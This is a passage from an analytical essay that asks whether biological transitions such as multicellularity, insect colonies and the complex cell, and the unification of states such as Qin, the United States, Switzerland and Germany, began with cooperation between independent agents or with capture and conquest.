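*Fair meiosis* does something similar inside the genome. Most animals have two copies of each chromosome, and meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy an even chance of being passed on. A gene can then do better only by improving the body that carries it. A rare gene that got into 90% of its carriers' eggs and sperm could spread even if those carriers had 40% fewer offspring, because 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is more than the usual 0.5. Complex cells also generally inherit their mitochondria from only one parent, which prevents two unrelated populations of mitochondria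 from competing in the same body.

Biologists disagree about how much these devices contributed to the transitions. West and colleagues think that active repression mattered little in most transitions within a species, because those groups were already clones or monogamous families and had little competition to repress. Jacobus Boomsma likewise thinks conflict played a minimal role at the origin of such transitions. Bourke agrees about clones, but argues that families had to settle who would become queen and who could replace her. He adds that lineages destroyed by conflict can't be studied, so the harmony of the survivors may give a false impression. That seems right, though it doesn't show how many such lineages there were. Part of the disagreement disappears if the single-cell bottleneck counts as conflict suppression, since it prevents competition that policing would otherwise have to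 control.

Coercion could even come before willing cooperation. *Eusociality through conflict dissolution* presents a model in which mothers manipulate some of their offspring into staying to help, although leaving would serve the offspring better. With this help, mothers evolve to specialise in producing young, which increases the benefit of helping. Eventually staying is in the offspring's interest too, and the conflict ends. The model shows that this path is possible, but not that any species took it.

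### How the arrangement fails

Building a large body takes many cell divisions, and each can introduce copying errors. Some errors free a cell from the controls on its growth, and its descendants then multiply at the expense of the rest of the body, as happens in cancer. Selection within the body favours these faster-growing cells even as they destroy the body they depend on. Selection between bodies favours stronger defences, but it acts over generations, while a tumour can evolve within one lifetime. The single-cell bottleneck doesn't protect against this, because it removes variation only at the start of life.

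*Selfish genetic elements* are stretches of DNA that spread without helping the organism and often harm it. Transposons copy themselves into new places in the genome. Meiotic drive genes bias the production of eggs or sperm, as in the example above. Such parasites are probably as old as genetic cooperation, and *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* traces their emergence to the first replicators.

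An organism can be a single agent for most purposes and still be divided on a particular matter. Many plants pass on the genes outside their cell nuclei only through their seeds. This limits competition between the two parents' versions but creates a different conflict. Pollen is useless to genes passed on only through seeds, and some of them make the plant male-sterile, although its nuclear genes would do better with both pollen and seeds. Even so, such a plant may grow and resist disease as a single unit. Colonies of the ant *Formica exsecta* likewise forage as one while the queen and the workers are in conflict over how many males and females to raise.

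Ordinary cancers die with the body they grow in, but a few transmissible cancers outlive it. Rainey describes examples in dogs, Tasmanian devils and marine bivalves such as clams, where cancer cells pass from one animal to another and continue to evolve. These lineages began as an animal's own cells. They now live as parasites and have regained the independent reproduction that their ancestors lost when they became parts of an animal.

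## Which biological transitions began with cooperation

West and colleagues describe the major transitions as forms of cooperation. Biologists call a trait cooperative if it benefits another individual and evolved at least partly because of that benefit. The word applies to cells that have never lived apart as well as to unrelated organisms that came together. A cooperative phase also requires its members to have interests of their own and be able to leave. Cells don't make decisions, so a cell counts as able to leave if it could survive and reproduce after breaking away.

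By this test, insect colonies clearly went through a cooperative phase. Most complex many-celled organisms came from cells that stayed together and had almost no conflicting interests. The complex cell could have begun as a partnership between cells or with one cell capturing another.

### Daughter cells that stayed together

Multicellular life has evolved repeatedly. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* puts the number of independent origins at more than 50. *Multicellularity in animals* puts it at 25 or more, and says most of these produced only simple groups whose cells can also live alone.

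In *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013) compared lineages whose daughter cells stay together with lineages whose cells gather from separate places. They collected data on 168 species from almost every multicellular lineage and asked which lineages had become *obligately* multicellular, meaning they can no longer complete their life cycle as single cells.

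| | Daughter cells stay together | Separate cells gather |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 149 | 19 |
| Lineages | 12 | 5 |
| Obligately multicellular lineages | 9 | 0 |

If the nine obligate lineages were distributed at random among the seventeen, the chance that none would fall among the five that gather is 220/24,310, or about 0.9%. The researchers' own analysis, which uses individual species and allows for shared ancestry, makes chance an even less likely explanation. Species whose cells stay together also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. They had roughly a hundred times as many cells, but the number of cells varied so much between species that this difference could be due to chance.

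Fisher and colleagues attribute the pattern to relatedness, since cells that stay together are clones. But cells that gather can be nearly as closely related, with a relatedness of 0.98 in one case. Either a little mixing does a lot of harm, or something else about gathering keeps cells independent. Perhaps cells that gather have kept the ability to live alone because they must live apart before they gather. Such a species could still become obligate if its cells came to need a group stage in every life cycle, but none in the sample has.

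The environment is another possible cause. *The evolution of multicellular complexity* reports that every lineage in its sample that became many-celled in water did so by staying together, while two-thirds of those on land did so by gathering. Water might therefore encourage both clonal groups and complex bodies. Fungi, however, became many-celled on land, form clonal groups and include obligately multicellular species. One lineage isn't conclusive, but it suggests that staying together helps complex bodies evolve even out of water.

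Gathering, in which separate cells come together, looks far more like a merger of independent agents, but it has produced no known organism whose cells must live as a group. Animals and plants began as groups of cloned cells, some of which could probably have broken off early on and lived alone. Because clones have the same evolutionary interests until mutations separate them, these groups had few conflicts to resolve. Animals and plants are therefore poor support for the idea that separate agents must first cooperate.

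### Offspring that stayed in the nest

Insect colonies also began with offspring that stayed with their mother, but these offspring could have left to breed on their own. In many sweat bees and in the tropical hover wasps, workers can still mate and found their own nests. A daughter that helps her mother gives up that opportunity, and her interests differ from her mother's. These colonies are still in a cooperative phase. Honeybees are past this phase because their workers can no longer mate or start a colony alone.

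Biologists have used records of how often females mate to try to work out how these families began. The records cover 267 species of ants, bees and wasps, from eight of the nine lineages of these insects that evolved eusociality. Judging by the species' family tree, the ancestor of each of the eight lineages most likely mated with only one male. Queens that mate with several males are common only in lineages whose workers have lost the ability to mate. This fits Hamilton's rule, because relatedness was high while workers could still leave and fell only after they no longer could.

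The eight-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence about causes than it seems. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* objects that single mating may have been common among all the early species in the group, including those that stayed solitary. If half of the ancestral species mated once, the chance that all eight lineages would start from such a species is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. If nine in ten did, the chance is 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the pattern is almost no evidence about causes. The biologist E. O. Wilson similarly objected that the survey lacked data on many lineages that never became eusocial, according to Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*.

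Models also give mixed results. Nonacs (2011), in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation*, simulated populations in which females mated once or several times. Helping often spread faster when females mated several times, because at least one offspring was then more likely to become a helper. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, criticises a more recent model with multiple mating for describing situations that have not occurred in nature. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, a study of the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*, suggests how both sides could be partly right. In its model, helping can evolve even if females mate two or three times, as long as colonies grow fast enough. At the growth rate observed in this wasp, helping could evolve only if females mated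 once.

The dispute is about why offspring stayed with their parents, and it casts less doubt on who the first members were. According to *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality* (Boomsma, 2009), permanently sterile castes have arisen only where offspring stayed with their parents. Insect colonies therefore support the claim that a cooperative phase came first, but the cooperation was within a family and did not require separate families to join together.

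### The origin of the complex cell

The cells of animals, plants and fungi contain mitochondria, structures that release energy from food. Mitochondria descend from a bacterium that came to live inside another microbe, an archaeon. Archaea look much like bacteria but belong to a separate branch of life. Because the two partners were unrelated and had separate interests, their union is biology's most promising candidate for a merger by agreement. Biologists broadly agree on what the partners were, but not on how they came together.

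The best-known account based on mutual benefit is the hydrogen hypothesis, which William Martin and Miklós Müller proposed in 1998. On this account, the archaeon lived on hydrogen and carbon dioxide, which the bacterium gave off as waste. An archaeon that pressed more of its surface against the bacterium got more hydrogen, so natural selection favoured shapes that wrapped further around it. Once the bacterium was entirely inside, it could no longer reach its own food, so the archaeon had to supply it. In other versions, different substances pass between the partners, sometimes in the opposite direction. All of them include a cooperative phase in which the microbes lived side by side and could still separate.

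In a rival account, the host was a predator that engulfed and digested bacteria, until one survived inside it and the host's descendants began to use the energy the bacterium released. In a third account, the bacterium invaded the host as a parasite and took energy from it, and only later began to supply energy to the host. Neither account requires the two cells to have cooperated before they became one.

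The host's living relatives give some support to partnership. In 2020, Japanese researchers reported growing one of the Asgard archaea, the host's closest known relatives. It feeds on amino acids and depends on other microbes to remove the hydrogen it produces. The researchers saw no sign that it engulfs prey, but it has long, branching arms, and arms like these could have slowly enclosed a neighbour. However, its lineage has evolved separately from the host's for well over a billion years, so the host may have lived differently. Other Asgard archaea carry genes related to those that complex cells use to change shape and engulf food.

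Arguments about energy are also inconclusive. Some biologists calculate that a cell without mitochondria would have had too little energy for the machinery of hunting, and others dispute the calculation. A bacterium can get inside another cell without being eaten. In mealybugs, some bacteria live inside other bacteria, even though their hosts cannot engulf anything.

The case that mitochondria began as parasites depends partly on how closely they are related to parasitic bacteria. Some genetic studies place mitochondria near *Rickettsia*, a group of bacteria that live inside cells and take energy from them, including the one that causes epidemic typhus. Other studies find a more distant relationship. Even a close relationship would not prove that the ancestor of mitochondria was a parasite, because *Rickettsia* could have become parasitic after the two lineages separated.

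A union between two organisms can begin with one harming the other. In 1966, the biologist Kwang Jeon noticed that bacteria had infected the amoebae in his laboratory and were killing many of them. The survivors' descendants came to tolerate the bacteria and within a few years could not live without them.

The evidence about the host slightly favours partnership, but it reveals little about whether the bacterium gained anything when it entered the host. Every known complex cell descends from an ancestor that already had mitochondria, so no living lineage preserves the earlier steps. The complex cell may not be an example of a cooperative phase between independent agents, though if it is, it may be the best one in biology.

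### Groups that evolved in the laboratory

Biologists have also watched single cells evolve into groups. Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, grew ten populations of single-celled baker's yeast in shaken tubes. At each daily transfer, they let each tube stand for 45 minutes and moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to fresh food. After a week, they replaced the wait with a short spin in a centrifuge. Both methods selected for fast settling, and clusters sink faster than single cells. After 60 transfers, branching clusters known as snowflake yeast dominated all ten populations.

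To find out how the clusters formed, the researchers broke some apart with an enzyme and filmed the loose cells for 16 hours. Each cell formed a new cluster by dividing, and none joined another. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* traces the clustering to one mutation, the loss of a gene called *ACE2*, which leaves daughter cells attached to their mothers. Each branch that breaks off descends from a single cell, so a new cluster is usually a clone even though it has no defences against cheats. The cells lost their independence through this mutation rather than giving it up in exchange for the benefits of a group.

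Selection then began to shape the clusters themselves. In a follow-up experiment with only five minutes for settling, clusters evolved over 35 transfers to grow to more than twice their earlier size before reproducing. More cells began to die at the points where clusters break, which allowed a large cluster to release more and smaller offspring. In one population, offspring shrank from 40% of the parent's size after 14 transfers to less than 20% after 60. This cell death, which looks like self-sacrifice for the group, evolved after the cells had lost their independence.

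Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023), in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, ran a much longer experiment. They deleted *ACE2* at the start, so every population already formed clusters, and then selected for larger size in 15 populations for 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations. In the five populations that grew without using oxygen, the average cluster went from about 100 cells to about 450,000 and became visible to the naked eye. The ten populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic. The large clusters had longer cells and tangled branches, which held them together even when individual bonds broke. To test whether clusters were merging, the team grew red and green versions of one strain together. All 70 clusters they examined had a single colour, so the clusters had grown as clones, without taking in outside cells.

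One weakness of these experiments is that yeast's distant ancestors were many-celled fungi, so it may have kept some genes useful for many-celled life. The single-celled green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* has no such ancestors. Biologists kept five populations of it with *Paramecium*, a single-celled predator, for about 750 generations. Two of the five evolved clusters, but none of the three populations without predators did. When the biologists exposed the algae to a different predator, single-celled strains suffered about 2.5 times the losses of clustered ones.

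Several of these algal strains formed clusters whose cells all grew from one parent and stayed inside its cell wall. But one strain held its cells together with a jelly-like material that also trapped passing free-swimming cells, so its clusters grew much larger. This strain is an exception among the laboratory groups because the trapped cells had lived independently. However, they became part of the clusters by getting stuck, which looks more like capture than agreement.

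Selection for groups does not always produce them, as the results for yeast and *Chlamydomonas* show.

| Organism | What the biologists selected for | Populations that evolved clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast | Fast settling | 10 of 10 |
| *Kluyveromyces lactis*, another yeast | Fast settling | 10 of 10 |
| *Chlamydomonas* | Fast settling | 1 of 10 |
| *Chlamydomonas* | Survival with a predator | 2 of 5 |

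The results for *Kluyveromyces* come from *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*. As its title indicates, some single cells kept benefiting from the clusters without joining them.

Experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* come closest to a cooperative phase. In still broth, some mutants produce large amounts of glue, stick to one another and to the glass, and form a mat at the surface. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of multicellularity* explains that each cell gives something up by joining the mat but gains more than it loses. Cells can also defect, often to their advantage. Other mutants then stop making glue but still benefit from the mat. They multiply faster than the cells that hold it together and can eventually make it collapse.

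In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) selected for bacterial mats that persisted and gave rise to new mats. In one version of the experiment, they removed the cheats. In the other, each mat had to produce cheats, whose descendants had to form the next mat. Only the second version led to a genetic switch between the mat and cheat stages. Its groups became better at producing new groups while their cells became worse at growing for themselves, although it is hard to compare success at the two levels. Rainey, one of the biologists who ran the experiment, suggests in innovations-report's *From single cells to multicellular life* that eggs and sperm may have begun as selfish cells of this kind.

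The mats had members that cooperated and could defect, but cooperation alone did not make the mats reproduce as units. They did so because the experimenters decided which mats would survive and multiply. A follow-up from Rainey's group, *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, suggests that a natural environment could have the same effect. For example, reeds in a pond could each support a separate mat, and cells from a surviving mat could recolonise a reed whose mat had collapsed. The study describes the cells as "unwitting players" in this competition between groups. The process resembles outside design, except that the environment, rather than a designer, determines which mats survive and multiply.

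### Growth without new partners

Some living things have become larger or more capable without separate individuals joining together. The seaweed *Caulerpa* has structures that look like stems, leaves and roots, and it can grow metres long, but it is a single cell with many nuclei. The slime mould *Physarum* also spreads as a single mass with many nuclei, and it can find short routes between food sources.

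Whether a giant cell with many nuclei is a group depends on what counts as a member. Fisher and colleagues count *Physarum* as many-celled, which makes sense if each nucleus stands in for a cell. The group is then made up of copies of one nucleus that have stayed together. It is also reasonable to describe *Physarum* as a single cell that has grown and copied some of its parts. Under either description, the nuclei cannot leave, because they cannot live outside the cell. In many fungi, separate individuals can fuse and bring unrelated nuclei into one body, where they may compete, but a giant cell can form without fusion. Giant cells show that growth alone can produce a large organism with coordinated behaviour. They are weaker evidence about power, because none has come to dominate its surroundings as animals have.

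Brains are better evidence, because they show intelligence increasing through the growth of one agent. Over roughly the last three million years, the brains of human ancestors about tripled in size. The extra tissue did not come from merging with other animals. Each brain grew from the same fertilised egg as the rest of the body, and its neurons could not have survived on their own.

A large brain accounts for only part of human power, because much of what people can do depends on knowledge and tools that they get from others. The large brain may also have evolved partly because our ancestors lived in groups. The animals in which it evolved already consisted of complex cells, whose own origin may have involved a partnership. Brain enlargement therefore shows that a large gain in ability doesn't always need a new merger, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that there was a cooperative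 phase somewhere in the agent's past.

### Components made within a lineage

Rainey argues in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that biologists have paid too little attention to the possibility that a lineage might produce a new component from within itself and later form a new kind of individual together with it. He calls this an *autogenic transition*. Parents must reliably pass the component to their offspring, so that natural selection acts on the combination.

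Most novelties never become parts of a new reproducing unit. A duplicated gene remains part of the old organism, and tools and languages affect how people evolve without joining such a unit. Transmissible cancers escape the organism they arose in and become parasites. The best evidence that a component from within can be incorporated comes from the *Pseudomonas* mats, where cheats arose inside the group and became its means of reproduction. If such transitions occur in nature, the parts of a new individual need not have started as independent partners. They might still develop conflicting interests before they unite, as the cheats did, but then conflict would come before cooperation.

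Rainey's main example for the future is a world in which institutions give every child an AI system derived from the ones its parents used, with some of what those systems learned. Families would then pass on people and AI together, and natural selection could favour some combinations over others. The AI would have begun as a tool with nothing to bargain for. He treats two other cases separately. AI systems that reproduced and evolved on their own could enter partnerships with people, and this would be much more like a cooperative phase between independent agents. A powerful system that never reproduced could change which people have the most children, but this alone would not create a new individual.

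Businesses could provide another path. They compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system held a firm's routines and accumulated knowledge, the firm's owners could copy the system to a new place and hire new staff to work with it. The new firm would resemble its parent, so competition between firms could act much more like natural selection.

Rainey had explored the subject with the ecologist Michael Hochberg the year before. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes their picture of a combined individual, in which people provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information. They base it on the complex cell, in which the archaeon gave rise to the controlling nucleus and the bacterium became a subordinate supplier of energy. Rainey warns that people could end up in the bacterium's position, and that having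 made the AI would not protect them. But Hochberg says such a change is not "necessarily threatening", since many past transitions also involved a loss of autonomy.

None of this has happened, and the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey does not predict it will. His proposal describes how a transition could avoid the usual starting point, but it is not evidence that anything has become powerful that way.

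### Failures that left no trace

Living species are poor evidence of how often lineages began in a particular way. Suppose that 1,000 lineages began as gatherings of free-living cells and one became an organism, while ten began with daughter cells that stayed together and five became organisms. A biologist today would find only those six organisms and might wrongly infer that lineages had rarely begun by gathering.

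Some reversals can be detected because close relatives survive for comparison. Several sweat bee lineages have gone back from colonies to solitary life, and baker's yeast is a single-celled organism with multicellular ancestors. Much older failures are harder to find because, as Ratcliff and colleagues note, the transitional forms between single cells and complex organisms are extinct, and small clumps of soft cells seldom leave clear fossils.

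The missing evidence could also hide cooperative beginnings. If a lineage first formed groups when separate cells gathered, then evolved a life cycle that starts from a single cell, its descendants would look as though their cells had always stayed together after dividing. Olson (2013), in *From brief encounters to lifelong unions*, raises the possibility that temporary gatherings of cells helped lead to the evolution of animals. *Capsaspora*, a close single-celled relative of animals, forms groups by gathering. Fisher and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming that the way groups form can change over time, and still found that staying together was linked to obligate multicellularity. But they too could study only surviving lineages.

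Laboratory experiments partly avoid the problem, because biologists can count the populations that fail. Nine of the ten *Chlamydomonas* populations under selection for settling never formed clusters. In nature, nobody would have known that those nine had been under selection.

This bias matters little for the strict claim, since one surviving exception would refute it. It matters much more for the practical claim, which depends on how often each route succeeds, because that rate can't be known without counting the failed attempts. Biologists know of one success for the complex cell and have no count of the failures, so they cannot say whether starting with partnership or with capture was more likely to succeed.

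## How states were unified

Records left by many of the states that disappeared show that separate political units became one mainly through absorption or merger by agreement. Only merger by agreement clearly requires the units to cooperate first, so it matters which process produced the most powerful states.

### Conquest where nobody could leave

In *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), the anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued that force created the first states. He defined a state as a political unit that covers many communities and has a central government able to collect taxes, draft people and enforce laws. According to rival theories, villages gave up their independence willingly. In one, farmers in dry regions merged their villages to build irrigation works too large for any single village. But in Mesopotamia, China and Mexico, states appeared well before large-scale irrigation.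 Carneiro claimed that no independent political unit, from villages to empires, had ever given up its sovereignty without overriding pressure from outside.

War alone can't explain where states formed, since people also fought in many places that never had states. Carneiro thought the difference was whether the losers could move away. Villages in the Amazon basin fought often, mostly for revenge, for prestige or to capture women. A defeated village could move to another part of the forest and farm there about as well as before, so war spread villages out and kept them independent. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in about 78 short, narrow valleys with mountains behind them, the sea in front and desert on either side. Once they had filled the good land, they fought over it, and the losers had nowhere to go. A defeated village could stay only if it paid tribute or became part of the victor's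 territory. Villages combined into chiefdoms this way, the strongest chiefdom took over its valley, and valleys conquered other valleys until the Incas ruled all of Peru.

Carneiro called this condition *circumscription* and argued that it does not require mountains or deserts. The banks of the Amazon had such good soil and fishing that defeated villagers often submitted so they could stay, and some chiefs ruled many villages. Among the Yanomamö of Venezuela, villages at the crowded centre of the territory could not easily move away because other villages surrounded them. These central villages were larger, fought more and had stronger headmen than villages at the edge.

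In a cooperative phase, each member can still leave. If Carneiro is right, the first states formed where leaving was hardest. However, he admitted that his account of Peru was inferential, and later cross-cultural comparisons cast doubt on its first step, because they suggest that independent villages hardly ever fought wars of conquest. In later work, Carneiro proposed that the first chiefs may have been war leaders of allied villages who refused to give up their powers when the fighting ended. In that version, the villages cooperated first, and then one of the partners took over the rest.

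### War, taxes and the number of states

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave a similar account of modern Europe. Theopolis Institute's *State-formation* (2011) reports his count of about 500 independent political units in Europe in 1500 and only twenty-something four centuries later. The starting figure depends heavily on what counts as a state. Germany alone had 69 free cities, besides many bishoprics and principalities, and Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018) gives a range of 80 to 500 for 1490, and about 30 for 1890. If the number fell from 500 to 25 over four centuries, it halved about every 93 years; if it fell from 80 to 30, it halved about every 280 years.

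Tilly's explanation starts with the cost of war. A ruler who wanted to fight needed soldiers, taxes to pay them, officials to collect the taxes, and merchants who could lend money until the taxes came in. Rulers who built up all this could defeat those who had not, and they kept much of it after the war. Tilly stressed that they did not set out to create national states and seldom foresaw them. He also argued that popular resistance kept rulers from simply taking what they wanted, and forced them to offer protection and accept limits on their power. The process therefore involved bargaining, but much of it was between rulers and people they already controlled.

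The count doesn't show how each unit disappeared. A marriage joined the crowns of Castile and Aragon. In 1803, more than a hundred German principalities, bishoprics and free cities lost their independence in a single settlement, which larger German states negotiated under French pressure. A writer for Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, thinks Tilly's account leaves out too much cooperation. Cities formed leagues for common defence, and rulers bound one another with non-aggression treaties. The writer argues that coordination problems mattered more than the threats leaders could make, except in England and perhaps France.

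### Federations as bargains under threat

The political scientist William Riker called federalism "the main alternative to empire" (quoted in *Federations and the Theoretical Problem*) because both bring large areas under one government. In his account, leaders who want more territory but cannot or will not conquer it offer their neighbours a share in a common government. The neighbours give up some independence in return for help against a military threat, or for a part in a conquest they could not attempt alone. *Origin, Operation, and Significance* (Volden 2004) describes this as a bargain among politicians with expansionist and military aims. Riker also claimed that every successful federation began with a military threat or an opportunity for conquest.

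Riker's federations fit Carneiro's rule about outside pressure, but the politicians who form them join together because of a threat from a third party, whereas a Peruvian village joined the neighbour that threatened it. A state that declines the bargain to federate is left exposed but still independent.

Cases of successful federation can't show how much the threat contributed. Most states have had some dangerous neighbour, so a historian who looks for a threat behind a union will usually find one. The reading notes on Riker at adambrown.info object that he should also have looked for threats that produced no federation. The members of the Atlantic alliance, for example, faced the Soviet Union for forty years and remained separate states. Members of an alliance can break their promises, and a common government with its own army makes such promises easier to enforce. Riker's theory does not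 explain when leaders will think that benefit is worth the loss of independence.

### What the Seshat data show

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tested theories like these against one another in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*. Their data came from Seshat, a database of historical societies, and covered 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. To avoid studying only the successes, Seshat's researchers had divided the world into ten areas and chosen at least one region in each where complex societies appeared early, one where they appeared late and one in between.

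The researchers measured a society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies and the specialisation of its government. They then asked which of 17 possible causes, measured in one century, best predicted those features in the next, after allowing for what the society was already like. They tried more than 100,000 combinations. Agriculture and war were the only causes that predicted all three features consistently. The strongest predictor was the joint spread of iron and cavalry. Irrigation, trade, public works and religion added little, and models that combined agriculture with public services instead of war fitted the data much worse.

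Their equation for size, without its random error, is

S′ = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16C.

S is a society's size in one century and S′ is its size in the next, on a scale where each unit is a tenfold increase. A is the harvest in tons per hectare, L is the number of years since people in the region began farming, and C rises from 0 to 2 when iron and cavalry have both arrived.

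Suppose that farmers harvest one ton per hectare and that farming is 3,000 years old. Without iron and cavalry, S settles at about 4.6, the value where S′ = S. With them, it settles at 6.0, which means a society about 27 times as large. The society roughly doubles in the first century after both arrive and is about nine times its old size after four centuries. These figures are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded and the calculation keeps the age of farming fixed at 3,000 years. They fit the history of Eurasia, where empires of around three million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did. On a smaller scale, several chiefdoms had long divided Hawaii, and soon after Western weapons arrived, one ruler used them to conquer the rest.

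The database records weapons but not how each state grew, so it does not show whether states expanded by absorption or merger. Cavalry could have produced larger states either way, by helping rulers conquer farmers or by giving farmers a reason to unite against raiders. According to the Complexity Science Hub, Turchin argues in *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025) that competition between societies favoured institutions that helped people cooperate within them. That theory is compatible with both absorption and merger.

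Some scholars also distrust the data. In an earlier Seshat study of belief in moralising gods, 61% of the entries on such gods were missing, and the researchers treated the gaps as evidence that the belief was absent. When critics used only the known entries, the result reversed, and the journal retracted the study. In 2022, Turchin and colleagues instead filled each gap with a range of estimates, but they still had to rely on coded judgements about distant societies.

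The Inca empire is an awkward case for the warfare theory, because the Incas had neither iron nor horses. The theory's proponents point out that the Incas did have llamas to carry supplies. The historian Walter Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History*, replies that llamas do little to explain such a large and varied empire. Scheidel is otherwise sympathetic, and he regrets that most historians ignore this research. Archaeologists may be more hostile. In the Science news report *Does warfare make societies more complex*, Turchin said that most archaeologists oppose the theory.

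### Qin and its rivals

In the third century BCE, seven large kingdoms ruled most of what is now northern and central China. Each had its own king, army and taxes, and they constantly made and broke alliances. Coalitions attacked Qin, the westernmost kingdom, in 318 and 241 BCE and failed both times. Qin also joined with several of its rivals to crush Qi, in the east, in 284 BCE. One of Qin's ministers later advised it to befriend distant kingdoms while it attacked those nearby.

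Although any kingdom could refuse an alliance, none had a real chance to refuse unification. Qin conquered the other six one after another between 230 and 221 BCE. Qi stood aside while the others fell, before surrendering with little resistance. The king of Qin then named himself First Emperor and divided the country into districts under officials he appointed. From that point, one authority could enforce its decisions throughout the country.

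Qin's conquest of the other six states is a clear case of absorption. A lasting merger among the six might have stopped Qin, but each had reason to leave resistance to its neighbours. Their failure to cooperate with each other helped Qin more than its own cooperation with other states did.

### The American states

The thirteen American states came much closer to a merger by agreement. Under the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781, each state kept its sovereignty and could veto any amendment. Rhode Island used its veto in 1782 to stop Congress from taxing imports, and New York blocked a later attempt. Britain still held forts on American soil, and Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American trade, so the states faced outside threats of the kind Riker had in mind.

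The Constitution, written in 1787, avoided the veto by taking effect among the ratifying states as soon as there were nine of them. A state could still refuse to join, but it could no longer stop the others, and it would then have to face their union from outside. North Carolina and Rhode Island were still outside when the new government began work in 1789. Rhode Island joined in May 1790, by 34 votes to 32, days after the United States Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

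In 1794 the federal government used powers it had held since 1789 to raise an army of about 13,000 militiamen against Pennsylvania farmers who refused to pay a tax on whiskey. But Americans still disagreed about whether a state could leave, and only the Civil War of 1861 to 1865 settled the question. The cooperative phase could therefore be said to have ended in 1789, when the federal government gained the power to enforce its laws, or in 1865, when states could no longer plausibly hope to leave.

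### The Swiss cantons

The Swiss cantons remained in a cooperative phase for more than five centuries. According to tradition, three rural communities in the Alps made a pact in 1291, and by 1513 thirteen cantons belonged to the alliance. They agreed to help one another in war and to submit quarrels to arbitration, and some of them jointly governed lands they had conquered. Delegates to their common assembly, the Diet, voted as their governments had instructed them, and a canton could usually ignore a decision it disliked.

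French troops imposed a centralised republic on Switzerland in 1798, which lasted only five years. In 1815 the cantons, by then 22, signed a new treaty that restored most of their independence. In 1845 seven Catholic cantons formed a league to resist the liberal majority. The Diet ordered them to dissolve it and sent an army when they refused. The war of 1847 lasted less than four weeks and killed about a hundred people.

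The winners wrote a federal constitution the following year. Voters or parliaments in most cantons accepted it, but five of the seven defeated cantons rejected it and had to join anyway. From 1848 a federal government controlled foreign policy, customs and the currency. Long cooperation had given the Swiss common institutions and the habit of using them, but they formed a single government only after a short war established that a majority could bind the rest.

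### Germany and Italy

In 1815, the German Confederation had 39 members, from the great powers Austria and Prussia down to single cities. Many of them, though not Austria, joined a customs union under Prussian leadership from 1834. Membership was voluntary, and Hanover stayed out for twenty years. When Prussia went to war with Austria in 1866, Bavaria, Saxony, Hanover and most of the other larger states took Austria's side despite their trade ties with Prussia.

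After Prussia won, the other states had very unequal choices. Prussia annexed Hanover and several others. The remaining northern states joined a new confederation that Prussia dominated. The southern states kept their independence but signed military alliances with Prussia, fought beside it against France in 1870, and negotiated the terms on which they would join a German empire. Bavaria kept its own railways, its postal service and the peacetime command of its army. The lower house of its parliament approved the treaty to join with two votes more than the necessary two-thirds, three days after the princes had proclaimed the empire. A central government could enforce common laws in the north from 1867 and in the south from 1871.

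The political scientist Daniel Ziblatt compared this with Italy, which the kingdom of Piedmont unified at almost the same time. Prussia built a federation and Piedmont built a centralised state, although Prussia was far stronger in relation to its neighbours. This is the opposite of what we would expect if leaders offer a federation when they are too weak to conquer. Ziblatt attributes the difference to the states being absorbed. Most of the German states had constitutions, parliaments and officials who could collect taxes and keep order, so Prussia could bargain with their governments and leave much of that work to them. The governments of southern and central Italy were weaker, and several collapsed in 1859 and 1860. Piedmont therefore had few governments worth keeping as partners, and it extended its own administration over the whole country.

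Simon suggested that stable parts make an empire easier to assemble, as they did for Alexander in Persia. If Ziblatt is right, stable parts are also more likely to survive within the empire. Even a conqueror may leave them in place when replacing them would do him more harm than good.

### Alliances that became empires

The two routes can mix, as they did with Prussia's southern allies and, more plainly, in ancient Greece. In 478 BCE, Athens and many other Greek cities formed a league against Persia, to which each member gave ships or money. When the island of Naxos tried to leave some years later, Athens besieged it and forced it to stay. Athens did the same to other members that tried to leave, and the league gradually became an Athenian empire. Most members had only ever agreed to an alliance they could leave.

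The Aztec empire likewise began as an alliance among three cities that had helped to overthrow a more powerful neighbour in 1428. One of them, Tenochtitlan, gradually came to dominate the other two. The Incas had a policy of trying persuasion before force, and Carneiro notes that the threat of attack often made smaller states surrender without a battle. These surrenders resemble Hoffman's negotiated surrender, in which the weaker side accepts terms because fighting would leave it with less.

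An alliance counts as part of a cooperative phase only if the allies later become parts of the same agent. Italy helped Prussia defeat Austria in 1866 but never became part of Germany, so their alliance doesn't count. By this test, the Athenian and Aztec empires had a cooperative phase and then absorbed their allies. Qin hardly had one, unless every temporary pact between future enemies counts, in which case almost every conqueror would pass the test.

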